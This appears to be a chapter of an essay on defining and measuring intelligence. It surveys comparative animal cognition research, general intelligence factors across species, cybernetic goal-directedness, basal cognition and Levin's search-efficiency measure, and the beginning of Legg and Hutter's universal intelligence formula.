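Other scientists mostly disliked the argument. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall that Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss called the hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, raised the practical objection that Macphail would accept a difference only after repeated reports of failure, which journals rarely publish, usually because contextual variables make failures hard to interpret.

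More seriously, the hypothesis may be impossible to refute, because there is no complete list of contextual variables and a defender can always suggest one more. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, concedes this, although he finds the hypothesis more plausible than it first appears and thinks many of the supposed differences are a matter of degree.

Pigeons have provided the best evidence for Macphail's hypothesis. Delius, in *Clever pigeons and another hypothesis*, reported that they could learn a concept of sameness and oddity in the right circumstances. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, explain what those circumstances are. The usual task shows the animal a sample, such as a circle, and then two choices, one of which matches it. A bird can learn the rule "pick the one that matches" or memorize the correct response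 to each display. Two shapes produce only four displays, so a bird may score well in training by memorizing them. Testing it with shapes or colours it has never seen shows whether it has learned the rule.

Early experiments with pigeons gave negative or doubtful results. Later researchers made the birds attend to the sample by requiring 20 pecks at it before the choices appeared. They also trained the birds with three stimuli, which raised the number of displays to 12. Under these conditions the pigeons matched new stimuli as well as monkeys did and, like the monkeys, failed when both new stimuli were shapes.

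The monkeys, however, had needed only one response to the sample and two training stimuli. Colombo and Scarf conclude that vertebrates share these abilities but differ in how carefully an experimenter must arrange the conditions for them to appear. This conclusion is much weaker than Macphail's claim. An animal that finds the rule under almost any conditions will solve more of the problems it meets than one that needs special conditions, and most people would call the first animal more intelligent.

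Primates and pigeons also differed in experiments that *Arthropod Intelligence?*, a paper about hunting spiders, cites. The primates learned to sort pictures faster when a rule about a single feature was enough, and the pigeons did not. In *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) argue from work on birds that species do vary in intelligence and that some animals use more than association. Macphail was right that a failed test is weak evidence of a difference, but a test too confounded to show a difference can't show that species are equal either.

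### General factors in mice and birds

Comparing individuals of one species avoids much of this trouble, because they have the same kind of senses and body. A researcher can give many mice several different tests and check whether the scores correlate, as Spearman did with schoolchildren. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed the results of such studies. Many of the mouse studies used the same five tasks: learning to fear a signal, acting to avoid something unpleasant, finding the way through a maze, picking out an odour, and swimming to a remembered place.

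| Animals | Tasks | Variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| 56 mice | The five standard tasks | 38% |
| 241 mice | The five standard tasks | 38% |
| 60 mice | Mazes, detours, working memory and control tests | 19% |
| 30 rhesus macaques | Six tests of memory and reversal learning | 48% |
| 68 border collies | Four detours, following a pointing hand, and telling quantities apart | 17% |
| 21 bowerbirds | Problem solving, mimicry and bower building | 27.5% |
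| 16 New Zealand robins | Six tests, including discrimination, reversal and spatial memory | 34% |

The methods differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Several are near the 40% typical for people, but a 2020 meta-analysis suggests caution in concluding that mice have about as much general intelligence, relative to special abilities, as we do. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, by Poirier and colleagues, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of only 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287.

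The two kinds of result are compatible. Most of the animal studies used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. If $p$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$, the share of the variance captured by the first component is

$$\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}$$

For six tests that correlate at 0.185 with one another, the first component explains 32% of the variance. In the one-factor model, the general factor would explain only 18.5%, because it excludes the variance specific to each test. Even if the six tests were completely unrelated, the first component would explain one sixth of the variance, or 17%, in an unlimited sample.

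In a small sample, chance raises the first component's share of the variance considerably further. With 16 animals and six unrelated tests, that share is typically about a third, so the robins' 34% is not much evidence by itself. The direction of the loadings is more informative, because six unrelated tests would all load in the same direction with a probability of only one in 32.

The mouse results are stronger than the others because researchers have investigated what the factor measures. One study of 43 mice compared it with 21 other measures, including running and swimming speed, balance, grip and reactions to stress. The factor did not simply reflect fitness or fear. It did correlate with how much the mice explored, which could have been a contextual variable. But anti-anxiety drugs and early experience of a dozen new environments both made mice explore more without improving their scores.

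The factor also correlates with working memory and with selective attention, the ability to ignore a misleading cue. Mice with high scores were better at finding an efficient search strategy in a complex maze and at working out what a new item meant by eliminating the familiar ones. Training the working memory of mice raised their general scores, mainly by improving attention. So the mouse factor reflects more than an ability to learn five particular tasks, although it might still reflect several overlapping processes, as Kovacs and Conway propose for people.

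Birds have had less of this kind of scrutiny. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* tested pheasants on tasks so alike that their scores should have agreed closely, but most of the correlations were weak and, excluding one pair of tasks, only half were significant. It also notes that in three other test batteries, between 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25. If scores on two versions of one task barely agree, a low correlation between different tasks may mean that the measurements are noisy. A single factor may also reflect simple association more than reasoning.

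### Apes and children on one battery

Among primates, the macaques' first factor was the largest, at 48%. But the macaques ranged from young adults to very old animals, and their scores on the factor fell with age. Mixing ages raises the correlations between tests, just as selecting pupils of similar ability lowers them. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* reports a general factor across 11 tasks in 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, but no factors for narrower groups of abilities.

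Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as remembering where a reward was, judging quantities and choosing a tool. Others were social, such as following a gaze or copying a solution. The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. The children did much better than both groups of apes on the social tasks.

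The profile of scores is more informative than an average over all 16 tasks. An average would put the children first but hide that they were no better than chimpanzees at half of what the battery tested. It would also depend on how many social tasks the experimenters had chosen to include.

Herrmann and colleagues later compared individuals on 15 of the tasks. The chimpanzees' scores fell into two groups, one spatial and one that mixed physical and social tasks. The children's scores fell into separate spatial, physical and social groups. Neither species showed a single general factor. The children's result is puzzling because general factors turn up in almost every large set of human test scores. If a battery does not reveal one in children, its failure to reveal one in chimpanzees is weak evidence that they lack one. Burkart and colleagues suggest that some tasks did not separate individuals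 well and that social tasks are unusual in tests of intelligence.

The results also depended on the method of analysis. Herrmann and colleagues decided in advance which tasks belonged together. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 13 tasks from the battery to 99 chimpanzees, used the scores to group the tasks, and reported a general factor. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in it, and the results were stable when 86 of the animals took the tests again two years later. When they rotated the factors, a standard step that makes each factor easier to interpret, the general factor seemed to disappear. Burkart and colleagues therefore recommend unrotated solutions, but a result that depends on this choice is not yet secure.

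### Comparing the averages of species

Other researchers treat each species as if it were one person taking a set of tests. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined experiments on 24 groups of primates in nine kinds of task, including detours, tool use and reversal learning. A single factor predicted 85% of the rankings, and the great apes ranked highest. Burkart and colleagues call such a factor $G$, to distinguish it from the $g$ that describes individuals of one species.

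Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) did the same with published reports of primate behaviour. For 62 species, they counted cases of innovation, social learning, tool use, tactical deception and extractive foraging (getting food out of something such as a shell or a termite mound). One factor explained 65% of the variance. It correlated with brain size, performance on laboratory learning tasks and Deaner's factor.

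These counts record what animals achieved with their abilities, while the laboratory tasks come closer to testing a generic ability to learn. The agreement between the two measures is the best evidence in this literature that achievement and general learning ability are correlated, at least in primates and at the level of whole species. But it doesn't rule out Macphail's explanation, because apes' good hands and colour vision would help with tools and foraging as well as with most laboratory apparatus.

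Locurto (2017), in *G and g*, thinks this problem is worse than Burkart and colleagues acknowledge. To rule it out, someone would have to compare species on the same kind of task by sight, smell and touch, and he doubts anyone will.

Studies that analyse individuals from several species together have found less support for a general factor. *A Modular Mind?* used data from 99 apes and monkeys of seven species on 17 tasks. Most of the variation depended on the species and the type of task, with no sign of a general factor. Burkart and colleagues reply that the relevant sample for detecting $G$ is the seven species, not the 99 animals, and that closely matched species may differ mainly in their specialities.

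### The case for general intelligence in animals

Burkart and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to reason and to adapt behaviour flexibly, and they treat a statistical factor as only a possible sign of it. They ask why natural selection would favour general learning, which is slow, needs brain tissue that uses a lot of energy, and may lead the animal to learn something useless. A specialised mechanism, or module, solves one recurring problem quickly and reliably. A digging wasp, for example, follows a fixed sequence to measure a hole and place its prey in it, and starts again from the beginning if interrupted.

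According to the cultural intelligence approach, social learning directs a young animal's general ability towards things worth learning, so the animal does not have to search blindly. Young animals follow their mothers, pay attention to what other animals are handling and copy adults, who must be doing something right because they have survived. The approach predicts that general intelligence should be most useful in species whose young learn from others.

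Burkart and colleagues add that animals can acquire skills that look like inborn modules, which they call secondary modules. A skill that takes effort at first may become fast and automatic, as algebra does for a practised student. Chimpanzees in communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees elsewhere do not. To tell secondary modules from inborn ones, researchers should check whether the skills vary between individuals and groups. Tests given only to adults may measure what general learning has already produced and miss the learning itself.

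The evidence for this is uneven. The mouse studies link $g$ to reasoning and attention, but Burkart and colleagues admit that researchers have done little of the same work in primates or birds, the animals that matter most for their theory. Buskell and Halina (2017), in *Domains of generality*, raise the octopus as a counterexample, because it solves problems flexibly despite having almost no social life. They also doubt that general intelligence is a single thing to explain. In grackles and New Caledonian crows, flexibility was not associated with innovation, problem-solving speed or brain size.

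### Why a factor within a species says little about other species

Several commentators objected to treating $g$ and $G$ as signs of the same thing. *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) predicts that abilities will correlate positively in most species, whether or not the species has any general intelligence. Mutations are random changes to a complicated system, so they usually make it worse. An animal with more harmful mutations is likely to be slightly worse at many things, even if each ability depends on a separate module. This could produce $g$ within a species but not $G$, which might instead come from differences in brain size or in the insulation of nerve fibres.

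Arslan, von Borell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Negative results are needed* that we should expect modest positive correlations by default, since intelligence in people also correlates with health and height, which are not mental abilities. A theory of general intelligence therefore has to explain why abilities correlate more strongly than this baseline, and the meta-analysis's average correlation of 0.185 may not exceed it.

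Lewis, Al-Shawaf and Anderson (2017), in *Contemporary evolutionary psychology and the evolution of intelligence*, add that tests can favour a species, as they can favour a culture. If the tasks resemble problems that one species faces in the wild, that species will do well on most of them, and a factor will appear across species even without any general ability.

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of correlation can differ. Species A hides food and has to find it months later. Species B gets its food by opening things. Five animals of each species take a spatial memory test and a puzzle-box test.

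| Animal | A: memory | A: puzzle box | B: memory | B: puzzle box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Average | 13 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

Within each species, memory and performance on the puzzle box have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because animals with fewer harmful mutations do better at both. Between the two species the relation is negative, since the species with the better average memory does worse on average at the box.

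Putting all ten animals together gives a correlation of −0.87. To see why, multiply each animal's distance from the average on one test by its distance on the other, and add up the products. Differences within the two species contribute $8+8=16$ to this sum, and the difference between the species contributes −250. The squared distances add up to 270 on each test, so

$$r=\frac{16-250}{270}=-0.87$$

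A researcher who studied either species alone would find a strong general factor and might call it general intelligence. That factor would rank the five animals in that species sensibly, but it would not show which species is more intelligent. That depends on how much weight one gives to memory relative to opening boxes, and the scores don't determine those weights. The averages of only two species must fall on a straight line, so a proper estimate of $G$ needs many more species.

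Conversely, species averages could rise together on every test because some species have bigger brains, even if individuals within each species showed no correlation at all. Where researchers have reported this pattern, Burkart and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the samples within species were too small to reveal $g$. That may be right, but it does not show that $g$ exists within those species, and finding out would require testing more animals. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* likewise concludes from primates that correlations between species may have quite different sources from the ones that underlie human $g$.

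Arden and Zietsch are wary of ranking species at all, because "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat", although they say that some animals clearly generalise more than others.

### Newer batteries and human-centred tests

Newer studies have tested more species, with mostly similar results. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, published in 2024, adds pigeons and notes that most of the birds tested have given results like those from mice and people. Song sparrows are an exception. Their scores gave two factors, and some tasks did not load on the first, though this may be because individual birds performed inconsistently from year to year.

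Dog researchers have started to check their factor against other traits, as the mouse researchers did. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* compares it with exploration and interest in new things, which are associated with learning speed in several species. The comparison is hard to interpret because curious dogs may get better at solving problems through practice, or may simply be more willing to take part.

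Arslan and colleagues complained in 2017 that there were no clear negative results. At least one paper now reports a negative result in its title, *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish* (Aellen and colleagues, 2021). If harmful mutations automatically produced general factors, fish should have them too, so such results could help decide between the explanations if the samples are large enough. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, another study of pheasants, points out that the same statistical factor might come from different processes in different species, such as association in animals and the use of rules in people.

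The choice of tests is still largely human-centred. The neuroscientists at a 2023 meeting described by Gogola and colleagues thought their field had become more human-centred, for practical reasons. Agencies and laboratories want results that apply to human medicine, and modern tools for studying the brain exist for only a few species. Researchers then tend to look for abilities that people value, such as language, abstract thought and long-term planning, and to treat an animal as intelligent to the extent that it has them.

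Crows solve problems about as well as some primates, although their brains are much smaller and lack the layered cortex of mammals. A search for intelligence that relied on finding a human-like cortex would have missed them. Yet crows and primates separately evolved similar circuits for working memory.

Research on ferrets shows how hard it is to stop judging other animals by what primates can do. In vision experiments, the hardest part for a ferret is often learning that the pattern on a screen is related to the reward. Ferrets also don't use their paws for fine manipulation, so a tool-use test would measure their dexterity as much as their intelligence. Gogola and colleagues suggest that ferrets may fall short of primates in tool use and in understanding others. They also report a common assumption that ferrets would not recognise themselves in a mirror, but acknowledge that nobody has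 tested this rigorously.

For their own discussion, Gogola and colleagues adopted Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition does not mention language or hands, but applying it to a ferret requires deciding which goals and environments to include. The environments chosen for a ferret would probably differ from those chosen for a human, for example by including more burrows.

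## Feedback devices, cells and plants, from cybernetics to basal cognition

We can take for granted that a ferret has goals and judge it by how well it achieves them. It is less clear whether a thermostat or a single cell has goals, although both keep some quantity steady when outside conditions change. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that this kind of self-correction makes behaviour purposeful, whether in an animal or in a torpedo that homes in on its target. Their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

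### How a thermostat and a homeostat correct errors

Suppose an old-fashioned thermostat is set to 20°C and the room cools to 19°C. As the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2001) describes in *Mind is About Information*, the drop in temperature slightly moves a piece of metal, which tips a small lump of mercury, which switches on the furnace. When the room warms up, the metal moves back and the furnace stops.

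A thermostat performs error correction in its simplest form, and the direction of the correction is fixed. If its switch is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool a room that is already too cold. The switch stays closed as the room gets colder, because nothing in the device detects that the correction is increasing the error.

In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from this kind of mistake. It had four units, each with a needle that could swing to either side of a central position. The position of each needle controlled an electric current, and the currents pushed the needles. Roughly,

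$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_{j=1}^{4}a_{ij}x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the distance of needle $i$ from the centre and $a_{ij}$ is the strength and direction of unit $j$'s effect on it. A single unit would obey $dx/dt=ax$, so a disturbance would die away if $a$ were negative and grow if it were positive. With four connected units, stability depends on all the connections together.

If someone pushes a needle and the connections are stable, all four needles return to the centre. If the connections are unstable, a needle swings to the edge of its range and trips a relay. The relay moves a switch to the next of its 25 positions, which changes some of the connections to new, randomly chosen values. If a needle still swings too far, its switch moves again, until all the needles settle. The four switches allow $25^4=390{,}625$ combinations. Ashby could reverse a connection by hand, the equivalent of the electrician's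 mistake, and the machine would step through new settings until it was stable again.

The homeostat therefore corrects errors both in the positions of its needles and in its method of correcting them. But it keeps no record of the settings that failed, so its searching does not improve with practice.

### Whether either has a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), thought this depends on how best to predict the system. An observer who takes the "physical stance" predicts it from its construction and the laws of physics. One who takes the "intentional stance" treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever it believes will satisfy its desires.

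Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws are more useful for describing a falling stone, because supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. For a program that plays Go, describing a goal is more useful, since "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the program's internal numbers. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

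In 2016 Sutton built this answer into John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He added that a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". A thermostat has a goal for a householder, who cares only about the temperature, but not for the engineer who repairs it. (Sutton (2023) also holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising a numerical reward.)

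This makes intelligence depend awkwardly on the observer. A chess program has a goal from a weak opponent's point of view but not from its programmer's, although the program is the same. If neuroscientists could one day predict a person neuron by neuron, that person might have no goals from their point of view. Sutton also doesn't seem to apply his definition consistently. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which *what is intelligence?* reprints in part, he denied that predicting the next token is a goal, and said of systems in general, "You have to have goals or you're just a behaving system." But by his definition, a language model has a goal for any user who can predict its behavior better from what it is trying to do than from its billions of weights.

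In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that an observer can interpret every system as acting optimally on some combination of beliefs and goals. The interpretation may be trivial. For instance, if a rock's chance of success is assumed to be the same whatever it does, then lying still is optimal. So being able to attribute a goal to a system is not evidence of anything unless the attribution improves prediction.

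Orseau and colleagues tried to measure that improvement. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two sets of descriptions. "Devices" reacted to their last move and whatever was in front of them, while "agents" headed for a balloon, with some mistakes. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

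where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the average probabilities that the agent and device descriptions give to the observed moves. The table shows the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
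| Changing balloons on the way, if agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| The same moves, if agents may change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |

In the third row, the agent descriptions make the moves about 940 times more probable than the device descriptions do. The last two rows describe the same moves, but the verdict reverses when the observer allows for a change of mind. An observer could also count the triangle running in circles as an agent by adding "wants to run in circles" to the list of goals.

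The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a test that excludes such goals in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. A hungry animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different signals. No single chemical explanation covers all these cases, so the goal of getting food explains what they have in common. A single mechanism explains every case of a thermostat's behaviour, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. The same is true of wanting to run in circles. The homeostat comes closer to passing the test, because very different connections can bring its needles back to the centre, but a single switching rule still explains how it finds those connections.

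Dennett denied that goals are merely in the observer's mind. In a passage reproduced on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* page, he compares a Martian who traces people's physical paths in detail with an Earthling who knows what they want. When the Earthling's simple prediction comes true, it looks like a miracle to the Martian, who has missed a pattern that survives many kinds of physical disturbance. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares such patterns to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful in physics, whereas the centre of all the socks he has ever lost is equally well defined but useless. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak to make beliefs and desires real, because Dennett never says exactly how they relate to the physical level.

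Once an observer has chosen a goal by which to measure a system's intelligence, how well the system achieves it is a matter of fact. Observers may disagree about whether a thermostat really wants the room to be at 20°C, but they can agree on how close to 20°C it keeps the room and which disturbances it fails to correct. Observers who choose different goals may still rank the same systems differently, and this risk grows when the goals are as unfamiliar as those of cells.

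### Goals in body shape and gene activity

Basal cognition is the study of sensing, memory and decision making in cells and organisms without brains. The biologist Michael Levin, one of its best-known advocates, thinks cells and tissues pursue goals that people overlook because nothing visibly moves towards a target. *Bioelectric networks* suggests we would easily recognise the clever things our livers and kidneys do if we had something like a tongue facing into the bloodstream.

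*Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) turns this into a proposal for comparing systems. A space is a set of states with some measure of the distance between them, such as ordinary space or the set of possible body shapes, chemical conditions or patterns of gene activity. The paper treats intelligence as competence in navigating such a space, and quotes James's idea of a fixed goal reached by varying means.

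For example, when researchers make a newt's cells larger, fewer cells join to form a kidney tubule of the normal size. When the cells are very large, a single one bends around on itself, leaving a channel of the same diameter. Tadpoles whose faces researchers have scrambled mostly grow into normal frogs. Their eyes and jaws take new routes to their normal positions, sometimes overshooting before coming back. A salamander's limb regrows from wherever it was cut and stops growing when it is complete.

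These examples go beyond the thermostat because the means change with the damage. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* suggests one way to grade such abilities. A system would count as more intelligent the more it can tolerate moving away from its goal in order to reach it, as a dog must when it walks away from its food to get round a fence. The filings pressed against James's card are at the bottom of that scale.

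Fields and Levin's theory of navigation is less discriminating. It describes navigation as reducing prediction errors at the boundary between a system and its surroundings, and they apply it to all physical systems at all scales. Hochberg's framework also covers systems as simple as crystals. A definition this broad needs a measure that gives some systems much lower scores than others.

### Search efficiency

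Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, supply one. They describe a problem space as

$$P=\langle S,O,C,E,H\rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of possible states, including the starting states and the goals, and $O$ is the set of operations that change one state into another, each with a cost $w$. The constraints $C$ rule out impossible moves, $E$ says how good each state is, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps the system can look ahead.

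Let $\tau$ be the average total cost of reaching a goal:

$$\tau=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i w(o_i)\right]$$

where $o_i$ is the $i$-th operation. Search efficiency compares this cost for the system with the cost for a blind searcher, which faces the same space, constraints and costs but chooses every move at random:

$$K=\log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

A system with $K=0$ does no better than blind search, and one with a negative score does worse. With each additional unit of $K$, the system reaches the goal ten times as efficiently.

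Their simpler case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal by pushing out parts of its membrane. The goal is $L=100$ micrometres away, about ten cell lengths. A cell wandering at random diffuses at a rate $D$ of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, so it needs roughly $L^2/D$, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, to reach the goal. The amoeba needs about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient, and $K$ is between 2.18 and 2.30.

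That figure depends on the distance chosen. A cell moving straight at speed $v$ takes $L/v$, so

$$K=\log_{10}\frac{L^2/D}{L/v}=\log_{10}\frac{Lv}{D}$$

If the food were ten times as far away, but still within reach of the signal, $K$ would rise by 1 although the amoeba would be no cleverer. The 100 seconds also seems too short. In Chis-Ciure and Levin's account, the amoeba extends one protrusion of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If each protrusion moved the cell forward the full 3 micrometres, the journey would take 500 seconds and $K$ would be about 1.5.

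Such choices can have a much larger effect, as their second case shows. When experimenters put planarian flatworms in a solution of barium chloride, which disrupts the electrical activity of cells, about 83% lost their heads within three days. By day 37 the worms had grown new heads that tolerated barium. In the new heads, the levels of some 2,700 gene transcripts, about 2% of the total, were higher or lower than before.

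Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to change exactly ten of those 2,700 genes. There are about $5.6\times10^{27}$ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about $6\times10^{27}$ seconds to try them all. The worm took $3.2\times10^{6}$ seconds, so $K$ is about 21. Nobody knows that the number of genes is ten, and changing this assumption changes everything:

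| Genes that must change | Genes to choose from | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,700 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 21.3 |
| 10 | 138,026 (all the worm's annotated sequences) | 38.4 |

The calculation also assumes that a combination is useless until all ten changes are right. Ashby had stressed how much this matters: if 20 switches each have an even chance of landing correctly and all must be right at once, a blind search takes about a million tries, but if each switch stays put once it is right, about six tries are enough. If the worm's cells could keep each helpful change, 100,000 of them could test every gene in one cycle and find all ten in ten cycles, or 12.5 days. On that baseline $K$ would be about −0.5. Chis-Ciure and Levin could fairly reply that recognising a partial success is part of the intelligence they want to measure, but then the score depends on how much of that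 ability the researcher has given the blind searcher.

It is also unclear how much searching the worm does. Planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, but Fields and Levin suggest that their cells may treat its effect as a familiar kind of problem, a change in membrane voltage, to which they have already evolved a response. In that case the worm has something like a stored answer, and using $K$ means crediting the worm with a search that its ancestors mostly carried out.

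$K$ also depends on which obstacles the researcher includes, as James's iron filings show. With a clear path to the magnet, the filings would reach it much faster than a random walk, so their $K$ is high. If a card blocks the way, they never reach it, while a random walk eventually gets round the edge, so their $K$ is minus infinity. Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as reaching goals despite unforeseen obstacles, but neither of their calculations averages over a range of obstacles.

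They acknowledge that "K is only as good as the null model", and see it as a virtue of the measure that it makes researchers state their assumptions. That is reasonable, and when two systems face the same problem the baseline hardly matters. It cancels when one subtracts their scores:

$$K_1-K_2=\log_{10}\frac{\tau_2}{\tau_1}$$

Nothing cancels when the problems are different. The worm's 21 and the amoeba's 2 therefore don't show that the worm is more intelligent, even though the measure was meant for comparing very different systems.

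### A slime mould and some peas

A barrier experiment gives more direct evidence about a single cell. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is one giant cell with many nuclei, and it leaves a trail of slime as it crawls. In 2012 Chris Reid, Tanya Latty, Audrey Dussutour and Madeleine Beekman put it in a dish with a U-shaped barrier between it and some sugar. The sugar spread through the jelly in the dish, so a cell that only followed the sugar would end up in the bottom of the U.

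On clean jelly, 96% of the slime moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours. When the researchers coated the whole dish with slime beforehand, so that a new trail made no difference, only 33% did. In a simpler test, the cells could grow into a clean arm or one covered with slime, and 39 of 40 took the clean one.

The slime trail works as a memory outside the cell. By avoiding it, the slime mould avoids searching the same place twice, which the homeostat cannot do. Like the robots in the chicks' box, the slime mould gets round a barrier without a map. The cell makes the slime, so it seems fair to count the slime as part of the system being tested.

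The evidence is weaker that single cells learn by association, as Pavlov's dogs did with a bell. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, which found clear limitations in experiments on bacteria, *Paramecium* and *Physarum*, and some failures to replicate.

The dispute is sharpest over plants. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn by association. They grew the seedlings in Y-shaped mazes, and for three days a fan blew before a blue light came on, which peas grow towards. The fan and the light were in the same arm of the maze for one group and in opposite arms for the other. On the test day the researchers used only the fan, placed so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the light's last position. In the first group 62% of the seedlings grew into the predicted arm, and in the second 69% did. Seedlings tested without a fan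 all grew towards the last position of the light.

Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with a larger sample and analysed the results without knowing which treatment each plant had received. The effect did not appear. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. They may be right, since small changes in conditions can hide a real ability, as they did with Macphail's pigeons. But other researchers found conditions in which the pigeons succeeded. Until someone does the same for peas, the original result is weak evidence that plants learn by association.

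### The objection that this is not cognition

Even a replicated result would not satisfy everyone. As Chis-Ciure and Levin recount, the philosopher Fred Adams argues that biologists who speak of cells "learning" or "deciding" are using the words for something else. He holds that cognition requires internal states that represent things and can be mistaken. These states must also represent a thing under a particular description, as someone may know a planet as the evening star without knowing that it is the morning star. A cell that responds usefully to a chemical may have no such states.

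Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with experiments that produce two-headed planarian worms. A planarian's cells maintain a pattern of electrical voltage. When researchers alter this pattern with a drug, without changing any genes, the worm still has one head. But if they then cut the worm, the middle piece grows two heads, and so do pieces from later cuts. The pattern therefore stores how many heads to build after an injury, not how many the worm has now. They argue that the pattern represents something that isn't yet the case, and that this representation can be wrong.

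This answers part of the objection, but so does a thermostat. Its dial can be set to 20°C in a room at 15°C, and a faulty sensor can give it the wrong temperature. The worm's target is much more complicated, and its cells have many more ways of reaching it. Neither the worm nor the thermostat obviously represents one thing under two descriptions.

Carrie Figdor has a different objection. She argues that biologists should identify a function partly by its evolutionary history and by the structures that carry it out, and that calling two processes "memory" because they play similar roles ignores both. Levin's side replies that such words are justified if they lead to discoveries that the usual descriptions would not have suggested. The flatworms are a good example, because someone who thinks of the voltage pattern as a stored target has an obvious reason to rewrite it and see what grows.

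Philosophers are unlikely to settle the matter by definition soon. Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that cognitive science cannot currently identify conditions that all cognition and only cognition meets. Chis-Ciure and Levin themselves accept that a high $K$ does not establish cognition in Adams's demanding sense. A cell can be good at reaching a goal without having the abilities that people use to reach theirs.

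## Intelligence as success at goals across environments, since 2007

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter judged an agent's intelligence by how well it reaches goals across many different environments, whatever means it uses.

Legg and Hutter compared their definition with a statement signed by 52 experts, which lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. They agree that people need all of these abilities, but treat intelligence as their effect. They argue that the abilities an agent needs depend on its tasks, so nobody can list them in advance, and that some agents may succeed through abilities humans lack. Their definition is therefore based on the ability to achieve goals, but it covers so many goals that a specialist scores badly.

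### The formula

At each turn, an agent sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result and wins a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, always guessing "one" is best. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can do better. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to work them out from the rewards.

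Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments $\mu$ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The value $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$.

Because rewards can add up to no more than 1, each environment also has to set how much its later rewards are worth. Without this weighting, which agent does better can depend on when the rewards are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds while exploring and 1.0 per round after that. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900.

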